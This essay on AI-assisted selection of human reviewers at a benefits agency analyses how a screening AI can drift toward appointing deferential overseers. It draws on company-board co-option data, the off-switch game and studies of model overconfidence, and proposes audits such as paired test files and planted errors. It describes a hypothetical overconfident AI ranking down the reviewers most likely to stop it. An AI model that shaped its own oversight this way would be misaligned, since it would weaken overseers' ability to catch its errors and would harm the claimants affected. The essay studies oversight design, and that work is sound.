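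In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem when he advised a company that made small loans. The company wanted to test an AI against its human loan officers using past applications. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

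The agency is worse off than the lender, because a lender finds out when an approved borrower stops paying, but an error that an appointed reviewer misses may never be discovered. The agency already has no results for the people it rejected, and undiscovered errors make the people it hired look better than they are.

Statistical corrections can do little about this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard adjustments for biased samples often fail here, even when the data contain everything that influenced the decisions. They would typically give extra weight to appointees who resemble the rejected applicants. If the agency never appoints anyone with an agreement rate below 90 per cent, no appointee resembles the independent expert, whose rate is 86 per cent.

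Without such overlap, an analyst can only calculate upper and lower limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this in a study of AI and bail decisions. D'Amour illustrates their method with his own lending example, assuming first that every borrower whose outcome is unknown would default, and then that every one would repay. If a different screening method would have chosen five entirely different reviewers, the limits would range from five people who catch nothing to five who catch everything.

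An employer can reduce the problem by sometimes choosing people it is unsure about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this idea on applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. One algorithm picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so that if two applicants had equal predictions, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both algorithms learned from the outcomes of their picks.

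The researchers estimated that the firm would hire 32 per cent of the people the first algorithm picked for interview, 27 per cent of those the second picked, and 10 per cent of those human recruiters picked. The first algorithm cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees from 9.4 to 4.2 per cent, while the second raised it to 24.3 per cent. Seeking out unfamiliar candidates reduced accuracy somewhat but brought in many people the first method would have passed over.

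A screening AI that explored in this way would sometimes shortlist people who disagree with it, and the agency could see how they performed. But the firm in the study could learn from a clear outcome, which was whether it hired the candidate. If the agency measured success by how few objections reviewers raised, exploration would only give it more evidence that independent reviewers are troublesome.

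### A panel of ten

When several people review the same decision, as happens in some organisations, the effect of losing independent members depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten experts review every draft, each catching 90 per cent of errors, and the agency replaces them one at a time with followers who catch 12 per cent. The table assumes that when one member misses an error, the others are no more or less likely to miss it.

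| Experts | Followers | Errors caught if one objection suffices | Errors caught if six votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 9 | 1 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2 | over 99.9% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 3 | over 99.9% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 4 | over 99.9% | 68.1% |
| 5 | 5 | over 99.9% | 31.7% |

Under the six-vote rule, the first two replacements lower the panel's chance of catching an error by less than three percentage points, and the fifth lowers it by 36. With five experts left, at least one follower must vote with them to reach six, even when all five have seen the error. An agency that checked its panel after two appointments would find almost nothing wrong.

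Letting any member stop a draft solves this but blocks too many correct drafts. The experts object to 10 per cent of correct drafts and the followers to 8 per cent, so a panel with five of each would stop about 61 per cent of correct drafts. Requiring three objections works much better for the mixed panel, catching 99.5 per cent of errors and stopping about 5 per cent of correct drafts. The benefit is temporary, because once all ten members are followers, the same rule catches about 11 per cent of errors.

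Real followers probably wouldn't object independently. They tend to trust the same drafts, such as those with fluent explanations, and so miss the same errors. In the extreme case, all five followers object to the same 12 per cent of errors and accept the rest. The six-vote rule then catches only 12 per cent of errors instead of 32, because the five experts can't reach six votes without a follower. The one-objection rule still catches nearly everything, unless the experts also miss the same errors. If all five experts missed the same 10 per cent, that rule would catch at most about 95 per cent of errors, even if the followers objected independently.

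### Evidence from company boards

Company boards are the closest well-studied human case. A board of directors supervises the chief executive and can dismiss him, yet he often influences who joins it. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, built a model to explain why such boards can still be effective. In their model, a board's effectiveness depends on its independence, which depends on bargaining between the existing directors and the chief executive over who fills each vacancy. The better he seems compared with possible replacements, the more say he gets.

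As in the agency's loop, a good reputation brings influence over the people who will judge the next results. In the working-paper version, Hermalin and Weisbach describe a chief executive whose influence depends on an estimate of his ability, which is updated from his past performance. A run of bad results can therefore reduce his influence and lead to a more independent board. The AI would lose influence in the same way only if its bad results became known independently of the reviewers it had helped to choose.

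Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, looked for the effect in data on about 1,500 large, medium and small listed US companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 47 per cent of directors were co-opted, meaning that they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. The researchers tested how closely forced departures of chief executives followed poor share returns over the previous year, controlling for the share of formally independent directors, the chief executive's time in office and lasting differences between companies. Because companies often present dismissals as voluntary, the researchers counted any departure before age 60 as forced.

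When co-option was one standard deviation (32 percentage points) above average, the link between company performance and the forced departure of the chief executive was almost two-thirds weaker. On a fully co-opted board it nearly disappeared. An increase of one standard deviation was also associated with 7 per cent higher pay for the chief executive, about $345,000 a year. The share of formally independent directors predicted little about dismissals.

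Dismissals followed performance less closely when boards were more co-opted, but this doesn't mean that chief executives with co-opted boards were safer in their jobs. The same estimates associate co-option with more forced departures at any realistic level of performance, perhaps partly because co-option tends to be highest at the end of a chief executive's tenure.

Coles and colleagues tested whether co-option was the cause by using a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required most directors to be independent. Companies that fell short added independent directors, who were all co-opted because they joined under the sitting chief executive. The estimated effects on dismissal and pay were in the same direction as before, but the one on dismissal was only weakly significant. The effect on company investment, previously small but significant, was no longer distinguishable from chance.

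The number of co-opted directors, who join a board after its chief executive takes office, has risen since the 2002 reforms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025). A rule requiring independent overseers can therefore increase the number appointed during the tenure of the person they oversee. Coles and colleagues found that formally independent directors made up about 69 per cent of boards however long the chief executive had served, while the co-opted share rose steadily with tenure. An agency that tracked only its reviewers' formal independence could miss a similar change.

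Co-opted boards seem less inclined to adopt some tools of oversight. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that they were less likely to adopt clawback provisions, which let a company recover pay from executives. This was especially true at companies that were likely to need the provisions. But *The bright side of co-opted boards* found that such boards promote innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails.

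The comparison with an aligned AI has a serious weakness because chief executives often want a compliant board. In the model in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020), board independence makes the chief executive worse off. Loyalty may also explain much of the effect. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) describes a social norm of reciprocity under which directors feel they owe something to the person who appointed them, and reviewers may not feel that way about software.

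Coles and colleagues' data can't separate loyalty that develops after appointment from the selection of people who were already sympathetic. Only the second has a direct counterpart in the agency, so their figures can't predict how much an AI's involvement would weaken oversight. They do make it plausible that people who meet every formal test of independence can still supervise someone less closely when that person helped choose them.

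### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations grow more uniform through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places where they expect to fit in, the organisation chooses those who seem to fit, and those who don't fit leave. None of these steps requires anyone to want compliance. If the cycle repeats for long enough, the organisation is left with a narrow range of people, who may struggle to adapt when circumstances change.

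If the agency's reviewers are known for approving most drafts, the job will attract fewer people who want to investigate claims. Frustration would also lead to attrition. A reviewer has a reason to resign if her colleagues regularly vote down her objections, or if her manager shows her records that put the AI at 99 per cent.

Attrition can change the team even if the screening AI has no bias. Suppose half the appointees are experts and half are followers, but experts stay for two years on average and followers for four. Followers will eventually make up two-thirds of the team. An audit of the AI's scores would miss this imbalance because it arises after hiring. If the agency then treats long service as a sign of success and trains the AI on it, the next round of screening will favour followers too.

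### What can stop the loop

The loop weakens when errors can be found without relying on the reviewers. Suppose 20 per cent of the errors that reviewers miss are found later, for example when a tax return contradicts a claim. The experts' record rises from 45 errors to 46 and the followers' from 6 to about 15, so the gap shrinks by 20 per cent. If half of the missed errors were found, the gap would halve.

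Boards respond to visible failures in a similar way. In their survey *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (2003), Hermalin and Weisbach list company performance and the departure of a chief executive among the important causes of board changes. But a failure leads to a corrected record only if someone traces it to the AI's draft, and the correction may come too late to help the claimant.

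Outside complaints can reveal errors sooner. Ensign and colleagues added crimes reported by residents to their policing model and found that this weakened the loop but didn't remove it. In the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, an accurate allocation would send the officer to the second district 52.4 per cent of the time. With reports and police discoveries weighted equally, their formula gives 53.6 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without reports.

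That improvement depends on residents reporting crime at its true rate everywhere. Benefit claimants are unlikely to report errors so evenly. People the agency wrongly refuses have a reason to appeal, but people it overpays don't, and many who could appeal won't know how. Complaints would therefore correct the record on wrongful refusals but not on overpayments. They would also achieve little if a follower handled them and upheld the original draft.

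Fixed terms would prevent followers from outlasting experts, since everyone would serve for the same time. But they also create more vacancies, and if the same AI screens every successor, the agency could replace its original experts sooner than it would through ordinary resignations. Limiting how long one AI system can screen applicants would address the buildup of bias more directly. It would help less if the next system shared many of the old one's blind spots, as leading models often do.

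The board evidence better supports having someone else make some of the appointments. Coles and colleagues found that boards with more independent directors appointed before the chief executive linked dismissal more closely to performance and paid the chief executive less. The agency could reserve some posts for people the AI had no part in choosing, but the voting rule must give those people influence. Five reserved experts on the panel of ten would catch 99.5 per cent of errors if three votes could stop a draft, but only about 32 per cent if six were needed.

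The agency can also correct its records. Ensign and colleagues repaired their policing model by discarding more of the crimes found in districts that officers visited often, which offset the extra attention. The agency could similarly divide the number of errors its reviewers record by their catch rate. The experts' 45 recorded errors divided by 0.9 give 50, and the followers' 6 divided by 0.12 also give 50. Both records then show the AI's true accuracy of 95 per cent, and the apparent improvement disappears. The agency can make this correction only if it knows each team's catch rate, which its ordinary records don't contain.

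## Whether an aligned AI could select for independence on purpose

An aligned AI would have good reason to work against this bias. It wants the benefits agency to make correct decisions, so it wants reviewers who will catch the 50 in 1,000 drafts that it gets wrong. It can also learn from published research how screening comes to favour deferential people, and change its methods.

The weakest version of this reply is that the AI can reduce the bias. A stronger version is that it can remove the bias, and the strongest is that the agency can know the AI has removed it. Evidence for the weakest version doesn't establish the other two.

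### How the AI could screen differently

Suppose the AI starts testing applicants on disputed claims instead of ordinary ones. It looks for old claims where an appeal overturned its draft, a specialist disagreed with it, or it gives different answers when it drafts the decision several times. The agency pays specialists to work out the correct answers for these claims only, and the AI's drafts are right on half of them.

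The table shows how accurately four applicants would decide each kind of claim when they can see the AI's draft. Their skill and copying habits are the same as in the earlier examples.

| Applicant | Ordinary claims (AI right on 95%) | Disputed claims (AI right on 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 95% | 50% |
| Skilled follower | 94% | 58% |
| Independent expert | 90% | 90% |
| Follower | 88% | 52% |

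The copier falls from first place to last, and the expert leads by 32 points. Disputed claims are probably harder for people too, but an expert who got only 70 per cent of them right would still score well above the copier.

The AI could also leave some decisions to others. Specialists could mark the tests, and the board could interview a few applicants whom the AI had ranked low. An AI that doubted its fairness could advise the agency to keep it out of the process altogether.

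Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a similar hope on a much larger scale, where AIs take over virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the risks. The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfect if they were aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation more so, while people remained able to correct them. The post calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". At the agency, the feedback loop would then run in reverse. Fairly independent reviewers would find some of the AI's errors, the AI would learn from those errors where it is weak, and it would choose better reviewers next time.

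Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. The post mostly assumes that the AIs are not secretly working against people, and an aligned screening AI would fit that assumption. The remaining difficulty is getting an AI to do good work on open-ended tasks that nobody can easily check, and choosing overseers is one such task.

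### Complementarity

Screening for independence is worthwhile only if people can add something to the AI's work. Complementarity, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, means that people and the AI do better together than either would alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for it by having an AI and online workers check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly. Individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among them raised this to 80.6 per cent.

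The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave its most common verdict as its confidence. Its confidence was 62 per cent or less for 280 sentences. The AI was right about only 60.5 per cent of these, compared with 71.3 per cent for the workers' majority vote. When the workers judged those 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3 per cent. It rose to 91.3 per cent when workers could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Also showing them its verdict and reasoning made them worse at judging the sentences it had got wrong.

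Jain and colleagues attribute this result to two conditions. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI found hard. An agency could therefore gain from reviewers who are less accurate than the AI overall, as long as they are more accurate on the cases where it does poorly. *Learning to Complement Humans* describes systems trained with this in mind, which learn to recognise cases they find difficult and seek human input on them.

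The experiment selected sentences for people to check, whereas a screening AI would have to select the people, which is harder and untested. The benefits also changed as the workers gained practice. In a later round, they were right 82.7 per cent of the time on their own. The AI's search results no longer helped them, and seeing its full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A screening AI would have to keep revising its criteria for a complementary reviewer as the AI and the reviewers changed.

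### When independence is worth its cost

Instead of weighting missed errors and false alarms equally, as accuracy does, an aligned AI should use the costs that matter to the agency. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Compared with someone who copies every draft, a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f* produces an average gain per draft of

gain = (1 − *a*)*cM* − *afF*

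where *a* is again the AI's accuracy. An independent reviewer with accuracy *h* has a catch rate of *h* and a false-alarm rate of 1 − *h*, so she is worth having when

*M*/*F* > *a*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *a*)*h*)

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the independent expert's. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time and she is right 90 per cent of the time, their odds are 19 to 1 and 9 to 1. She is worth having if a missed error is more than 19/9, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false alarm.

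The table gives this minimum cost ratio for four reviewers, assuming their catch rates and false-alarm rates stay the same as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | Independent novice | Independent expert | Careful reviewer | Selective reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 12.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 66 | 11 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 666 | 111 | 57 | 23 |

When 95 per cent of drafts are correct, an aligned AI should usually want the expert, because leaving a family without rent money is surely more than twice as bad as asking a specialist to recheck a file. When 99.9 per cent are correct, she would object to about 100 correct drafts in 1,000 to catch a single error, and the AI could honestly conclude that catching it doesn't justify so many needless objections.

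That conclusion does not account for rare breakdowns. Suppose the AI is normally right 99.9 per cent of the time, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a change in the law will reduce its accuracy to 50 per cent without anyone noticing. Its expected error rate is then about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the minimum cost ratio for the expert falls from 111 to about 18. An AI that took this risk seriously would value independence much more than its usual performance seems to justify.

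In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reach a related result about a robot that wants to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to stop it. If she always chooses well, letting her decide never makes things worse, and it helps whenever the plan might be either good or bad. If she sometimes makes mistakes, letting her decide helps only if the robot is uncertain enough about what she wants. A toddler in a self-driving car is the paper's example of someone too error-prone to be given the switch.

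If the plan can only be good (a gain of *F*) or bad (a loss of *M*), and acting at once is better than doing nothing, the robot's gain from waiting has the same formula as the reviewer's gain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The robot in these models doesn't choose who holds the switch, but a screening AI partly does. If it were too sure of itself, it would give low rankings to the people most likely to stop it, and so wouldn't need to disable the switch.

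Suppose the agency's AI is right 95 per cent of the time but estimates its accuracy at 99 per cent, and a missed error does five times as much harm as a false alarm. The AI would calculate that hiring the expert instead of a copier would raise the harm done by mistakes from 50 to 104 units per 1,000 drafts, when she would actually cut it from 250 to 120. It would therefore turn her down even though it was trying to minimise harm.

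### How well AIs know their own accuracy

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that overconfidence is common in AI models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks and then estimate the chance that each solution was correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73 per cent on average and succeeded on 35 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 per cent and succeeded on 22, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 and succeeded on 27. The estimates were also little better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

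These models date from late 2025, but a more recent study found the same tendency. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line computer tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) shows how overconfidence can lead to bad decisions. The researchers offered models a series of nine coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that a model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some learned from failure to accept fewer and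 earned more, but every model still overestimated its chances. An overconfident screening AI could undervalue independence in the same way, by reasoning well from too high an estimate of its own abilities.

Most of these tasks were far harder than the agency's claims, and the results don't show how an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time would rate itself. Such a system can overestimate its accuracy by at most five points, but small errors matter more near the top of the scale. Overestimating by four points, from 95 to 99 per cent, makes the minimum cost ratio for the expert five times as high.

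An AI may have a better idea of which cases it finds hard than of how accurate it is overall. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were comparatively unreliable, but on many tasks their more extreme predictions were more accurate. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), however, found that across 12 models and 38 tasks, models' reports of their ability and the effort a task required predicted success better than their stated confidence did.

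The agency can have specialists check a random sample of drafts instead of relying on self-estimates. An AI that is right 95 per cent of the time has less than a 4 per cent chance of making one mistake or none in 100 drafts, so a sample of 100 would usually reveal that it isn't 99 per cent accurate. Distinguishing 99 per cent from 99.9 per cent requires a much larger sample, because a 99 per cent accurate AI will make no mistakes in 100 drafts more than a third of the time.

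### Errors the AI doesn't suspect

An AI may know its overall accuracy without knowing where its errors are, and in that case it can't deliberately choose people who would catch them. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts. Roughly 111 were among the 280 sentences it was unsure about, which leaves about 125, more than half, among the sentences that no human checked. A test built from claims the AI finds doubtful would also miss the errors in claims it doesn't doubt.

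Other AIs may not reveal the gap either. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began on software tasks, whether an attempt would succeed. The models agreed in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. When the researchers told them to look for bugs in the finished work, the models agreed in 44 per cent of cases and were right in 38 per cent of those.

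An aligned AI can choose people with varied knowledge without knowing whose knowledge it will need. Suppose benefit claims involve ten specialist subjects, and the AI is weak on one of them but doesn't know which. Five reviewers with the same specialism have a one-in-ten chance of covering it, while five with different specialisms have a one-in-two chance. The AI could also give extra credit to candidates it finds hard to assess, as the exploring algorithm in Li and colleagues' hiring study did.

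Variety among overseers helps only if the AI recognises the differences that matter. It can recruit both a lawyer and a bookkeeper because job titles are easy to compare, but it may not think to look for someone who has lived on irregular wages and knows what those payslips look like. Random checks by specialists would reveal some of these gaps but could miss rare ones for years.

### Staged dissent

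Once applicants learn that the AI wants independent people, some will pretend to be independent. If the AI treats frequent objections as a sign of independence, a pretender who rejects every fifth draft without reading it would look more independent than the expert, because the pretender would object to 200 of every 1,000 ordinary drafts and the expert to only 140.

The AI can prevent staged dissent by rewarding correct judgements instead of objections. On the disputed claims, where half the drafts are wrong, someone who objects at random will be right about half the time however often she objects, while the expert will be right 90 per cent of the time. An applicant then gains nothing by staging dissent, provided specialists have supplied the correct answers and the answers haven't leaked.

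Interviews are harder to protect against faking, because an applicant can rehearse a story about the day she overruled a computer, and the AI has no way to check it. A sycophantic AI might even favor her for telling it.

A good score on disputed claims also shows only that a candidate can judge independently when getting the job depends on it. She will probably suspect every draft in a test where half are wrong, but she may start trusting them at work, where 95 in 100 are right and files are piling up. The AI can select for the ability to judge independently, but it has much less evidence about who will keep doing so.

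### Needless objections

Independence alone doesn't make someone a good overseer. The independent novice objects to 40 per cent of correct drafts, so when the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, she is worth having only if a missed error does at least 12.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Each needless objection delays a payment or takes up a specialist's time, and colleagues may stop listening to someone whose objections are usually wrong. An AI that overcorrected for its bias could fill the team with such people.

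It can avoid this by ranking applicants on the gain formula, which counts both their catches and their false alarms. The agency can also make false alarms less harmful. If a reviewer's objection immediately reverses a decision, a false alarm harms a claimant, but if the objection only sends the file to a specialist, a false alarm may waste twenty minutes. Sending files to a specialist makes an independent reviewer worth having in a much wider range of cases.

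Sending people only the doubtful cases also helps. On the 280 sentences that the DeepMind AI was unsure about, individual workers without its help caught 61.5 per cent of its wrong verdicts and disagreed with 28.7 per cent of its correct ones. In the agency's formula, these rates give a minimum cost ratio of about 0.7, so independent checking of these sentences would be worthwhile even if a false alarm did somewhat more harm than a missed error. For workers who saw the AI's search results and quotations, the ratio falls to about 0.5.

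For routine claims that an AI almost never gets wrong, this argument also works against independence. If the agency has measured the AI's accuracy properly and breakdowns are unlikely, a reviewer who second-guesses every draft could do more harm than good. An aligned AI should then tell the agency that those claims don't need a reviewer, instead of recommending a deferential one who makes it look as if someone is checking.

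### Who decides which objections are reasonable

The AI might welcome disagreement but would still have to decide which objections make sense. On a subject it understands poorly, it may give a low mark to an objection that identifies a real flaw because the objection looks confused to it.

Models can fail to recognise a correct solution even when shown one. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts that the same small model had made at a task, and asked it to pick a successful one. On one set of 100 tasks, a perfect judge would have picked a successful attempt 85 per cent of the time, and random choice 42 per cent. GLM-5.2 did so 64.6 per cent of the time, achieving a little more than half of the possible improvement over random choice.

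Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed six open-weight models the same answers, either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on the measure. Presenting an answer as the user's made the models' confidence more accurate. A screening AI could apply this finding by comparing two answers without being told which is its own. That would help correct a preference for its own answers, but it wouldn't help the AI assess an argument it can't follow.

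The most convincing solution is to have someone other than the AI judge the objections. Specialists could do this, while the AI only arranges the tests and adds up the scores. But if the AI also recommends the specialists, the same problem arises in choosing them. The agency can avoid that by using judges the AI had no part in choosing, such as an appeals tribunal whose past rulings supply the correct answers.

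By then, the tribunal and the specialists deserve most of the credit for selecting independent people. An AI that hands over decisions when it should is still useful, but here that depends on the agency having someone competent to make them.

### Legitimacy

A claimant who loses her case might reasonably ask why the system under review helped choose the reviewer. Her objection is about who has the right to choose, so the agency wouldn't answer it by replying, even correctly, that the reviewer is excellent and has a high catch rate. Football supporters would similarly object to the home club choosing the referee, even if it picked the best one in the league.

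One possible answer is that the AI only advises. The human board makes the appointments and is accountable for them, and it can publish the criteria and ignore the AI's ranking. Redwood Research similarly says that much more powerful systems should remain open to correction by a group or institution that people ultimately run.

That answer is weak if the board meets only ten of the 200 applicants, because the board then takes responsibility for a choice the AI has largely made. It is stronger if the board can see every application and regularly interviews people the AI rejected. The agency might also ask claimants' organisations to approve the process in advance or to fill some of the posts themselves.

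An aligned AI may conclude that it should have no role in choosing its own reviewers, even if it would choose well. The agency would then lose any advantage the AI has over human recruiters, but nobody has shown that it has one in filling oversight posts, so the loss may be small.

### Reducing the bias, removing it and knowing

Reasonable evidence suggests that an AI could reduce the bias. Telling models to look for bugs lowered their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, and changing who appeared to have written an answer improved models' estimates in another experiment. Testing applicants on disputed claims with known answers would also stop the AI from rewarding those who copy. These measures are all practical, but no known study has tried them in selecting overseers.

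Saying an AI could remove the bias is a much stronger claim than saying it could reduce it. The coding models were still overconfident after looking for bugs, and simple measures reduced models' preference for their own résumé summaries without ending it. To remove the bias completely, an AI would have to allow for errors it hasn't found and for applicants who behave differently once they have the job. If it doesn't know how large the bias is, it could also overcorrect and start favouring people who object for the sake of it. It might get the balance right by luck, but nobody has described a method that guarantees it.

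Even if the AI removed the bias, its own report of success would be weak evidence. Suppose the agency thinks there is an even chance that the AI has succeeded. Suppose also that an AI that has succeeded says so 95 per cent of the time, and that one that has failed still claims success 80 per cent of the time, because it often mistakenly believes it has succeeded. Hearing the claim then raises the agency's estimate from 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent.

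## How outsiders could check what the AI selected for

Better evidence would have to come from people who depend on neither the AI nor the agency, such as a regulator, an auditor or a claimants' organisation. They need to know whether the AI's scores penalise candidates who dispute its judgement and whether the people it recommended catch its errors, but they don't need to work out what the AI intended.

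To check what the AI selected for, outsiders could compare its scores for matched candidates, plant errors in the work the appointees review, see which mistakes the appointees share with the AI, and compare the appointees with reviewers the AI had no part in choosing. No known study has applied any of these methods to overseers chosen by an AI. The agency would also have to let outsiders run the same version of the AI with the same instructions and place test material among the agency's real work.

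### Paired files

Researchers often test for discrimination in hiring with correspondence studies. They send employers made-up applications that are identical except for one trait, such as a name associated with a particular ethnic group, and count the replies to each version. If one version consistently gets fewer replies, the trait is the likely reason. The same method could test whether a screening AI is biased against people who dispute it, though this is not an established use.

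The outsiders would start with old claims on which the AI had drafted a decision. For each claim, they would write two test answers of the same length and tone, one endorsing the draft and one disputing it, and attach the same CV to both. They would submit them separately, through the same channel as real applications. They would then calculate the gap by subtracting the disputing candidate's score from the endorsing candidate's.

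The meaning of a gap depends on who was right, so the test needs claims the draft got right, claims it got wrong, and claims nobody can verify. The table shows invented average gaps, on a ten-point scale, for four kinds of screening AI.

| Screening AI | Draft right | Draft wrong | Cannot be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every answer correctly | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Marks by agreement | +3 | +3 | +3 |
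| Overlooks its own errors | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Rewards any objection | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The disputing candidate deserves a lower score if the draft is right, because she has made a mistake, and a higher score if it is wrong, because she has caught an error. A positive gap on wrong drafts means the AI is turning people away for catching its errors, whatever the cause.

The unverifiable claims help to identify that cause. The most useful are those the rules leave to an official's discretion, where two competent people could decide differently. An AI that merely overlooks its errors has no reason to prefer either answer on these claims, but one that marks by agreement will still prefer its own. If a claim is unverifiable only because someone lost a document, the gap is harder to interpret, because an AI with a good record has some reason to think its own answer is right.

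Even a small difference in scores can change a shortlist. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the AI shortlists the top 40 of 200. If few applicants dispute the drafts, a quarter-point penalty for doing so would lower a disputing applicant's chance of being shortlisted from 20 to about 14 per cent.

If the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of one point, outsiders would need about 125 pairs of each kind to detect an average gap that small. That would give them an 80 per cent chance of finding a real gap of that size (the test's power) and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when none exists (its significance level). Testing three kinds of claim would therefore take about 750 files, which an AI can score quickly.

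Random variation in the AI's scoring shouldn't make this impractical. In their audit of AI evaluators, Pagan and colleagues had each model score the same material four times, and the average standard deviation between runs was half a point or less on a ten-point scale. Their results also favor testing complete applications, because seeing the CV changed how much each model was swayed by which AI had written the cover letter. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most swayed when the models saw only the letter. When they also saw the CV, it was the least swayed and DeepSeek V3.2 was the most. Outsiders who tested only the disputed answer could therefore miss a bias in how the AI scores full applications, or find one that isn't there.

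The hardest part is writing answers that differ only in whether they dispute the draft. An objection needs reasons, and the answer might lose marks because a reason is awkwardly worded. Outsiders could avoid this by keeping the candidate's answer the same and changing the draft. The answer "she is entitled to the money" endorses a draft that says she is and disputes a draft that says she isn't, so a difference in scores can't come from the candidate's prose. But one of those drafts will contradict what the AI would normally have decided, so this test measures how the AI reacts to disagreement with the draft it is shown, which may differ from how it reacts to disagreement with its own view.

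Outsiders could also change the name on the draft. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which attaching a model's name to a text shifted evaluators' preferences by up to 50 per cent, regardless of who wrote it. If a screening AI penalised candidates for disputing its own drafts but not for disputing the same drafts under a human official's name, it would be favouring deference to itself in particular.

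A good result on paired files would apply only to the version of the AI that outsiders tested, and only to its scoring. The agency could still end up with deferential reviewers because wary people didn't apply, because applicants had softened their answers, or because the independent reviewers resigned first. To find that out, outsiders would have to test the reviewers themselves.

### Planted errors

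Airports already test their staff this way. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real passengers' bags, using a system called threat image projection. Officers are supposed to identify these items, and TSA policy requires further training for any officer who finds less than a target percentage in a month.

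The TSA says in *Covert Testing* that the system has tens of thousands of images, and that officers can encounter one in any carry-on bag at any time. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and it reviews images that officers often miss in case they are unrealistically hard.

At the benefits agency, outsiders could insert a mistake into a correct draft, for example by applying last year's income limit or counting a payslip twice. A reviewer would receive the draft among her ordinary files. The outsiders would keep a list of these drafts and withdraw any that she approved, before the decision reached a claimant. They would also need to measure how often she flagged drafts known to be correct.

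The results would give the agency its reviewers' catch rate, the figure it needs to correct its records of the AI's accuracy.

Planting errors also makes the test much shorter. To find out whether two groups of reviewers have different catch rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, outsiders need roughly this many errors per group:

errors per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The number 7.84 comes from requiring 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level. For catch rates of 50 and 70 per cent, the formula gives about 90 errors per group. The table shows how many ordinary decisions each group would have to review to encounter that many natural errors.

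| Catch rates | Errors per group | Decisions if the AI errs on 5% | Decisions if the AI errs on 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 29 | 580 | 29,000 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 1,800 | 90,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 7,700 | 385,000 |

Without planted errors, specialists would have to recheck all of these decisions, because nobody knows in advance which ones the reviewers got wrong. At three hours per file, 1,800 decisions would take one specialist about three years, and 90,000 would take about 150 years. As the AI improves, it becomes harder to tell from its natural errors whether anyone is checking it properly.

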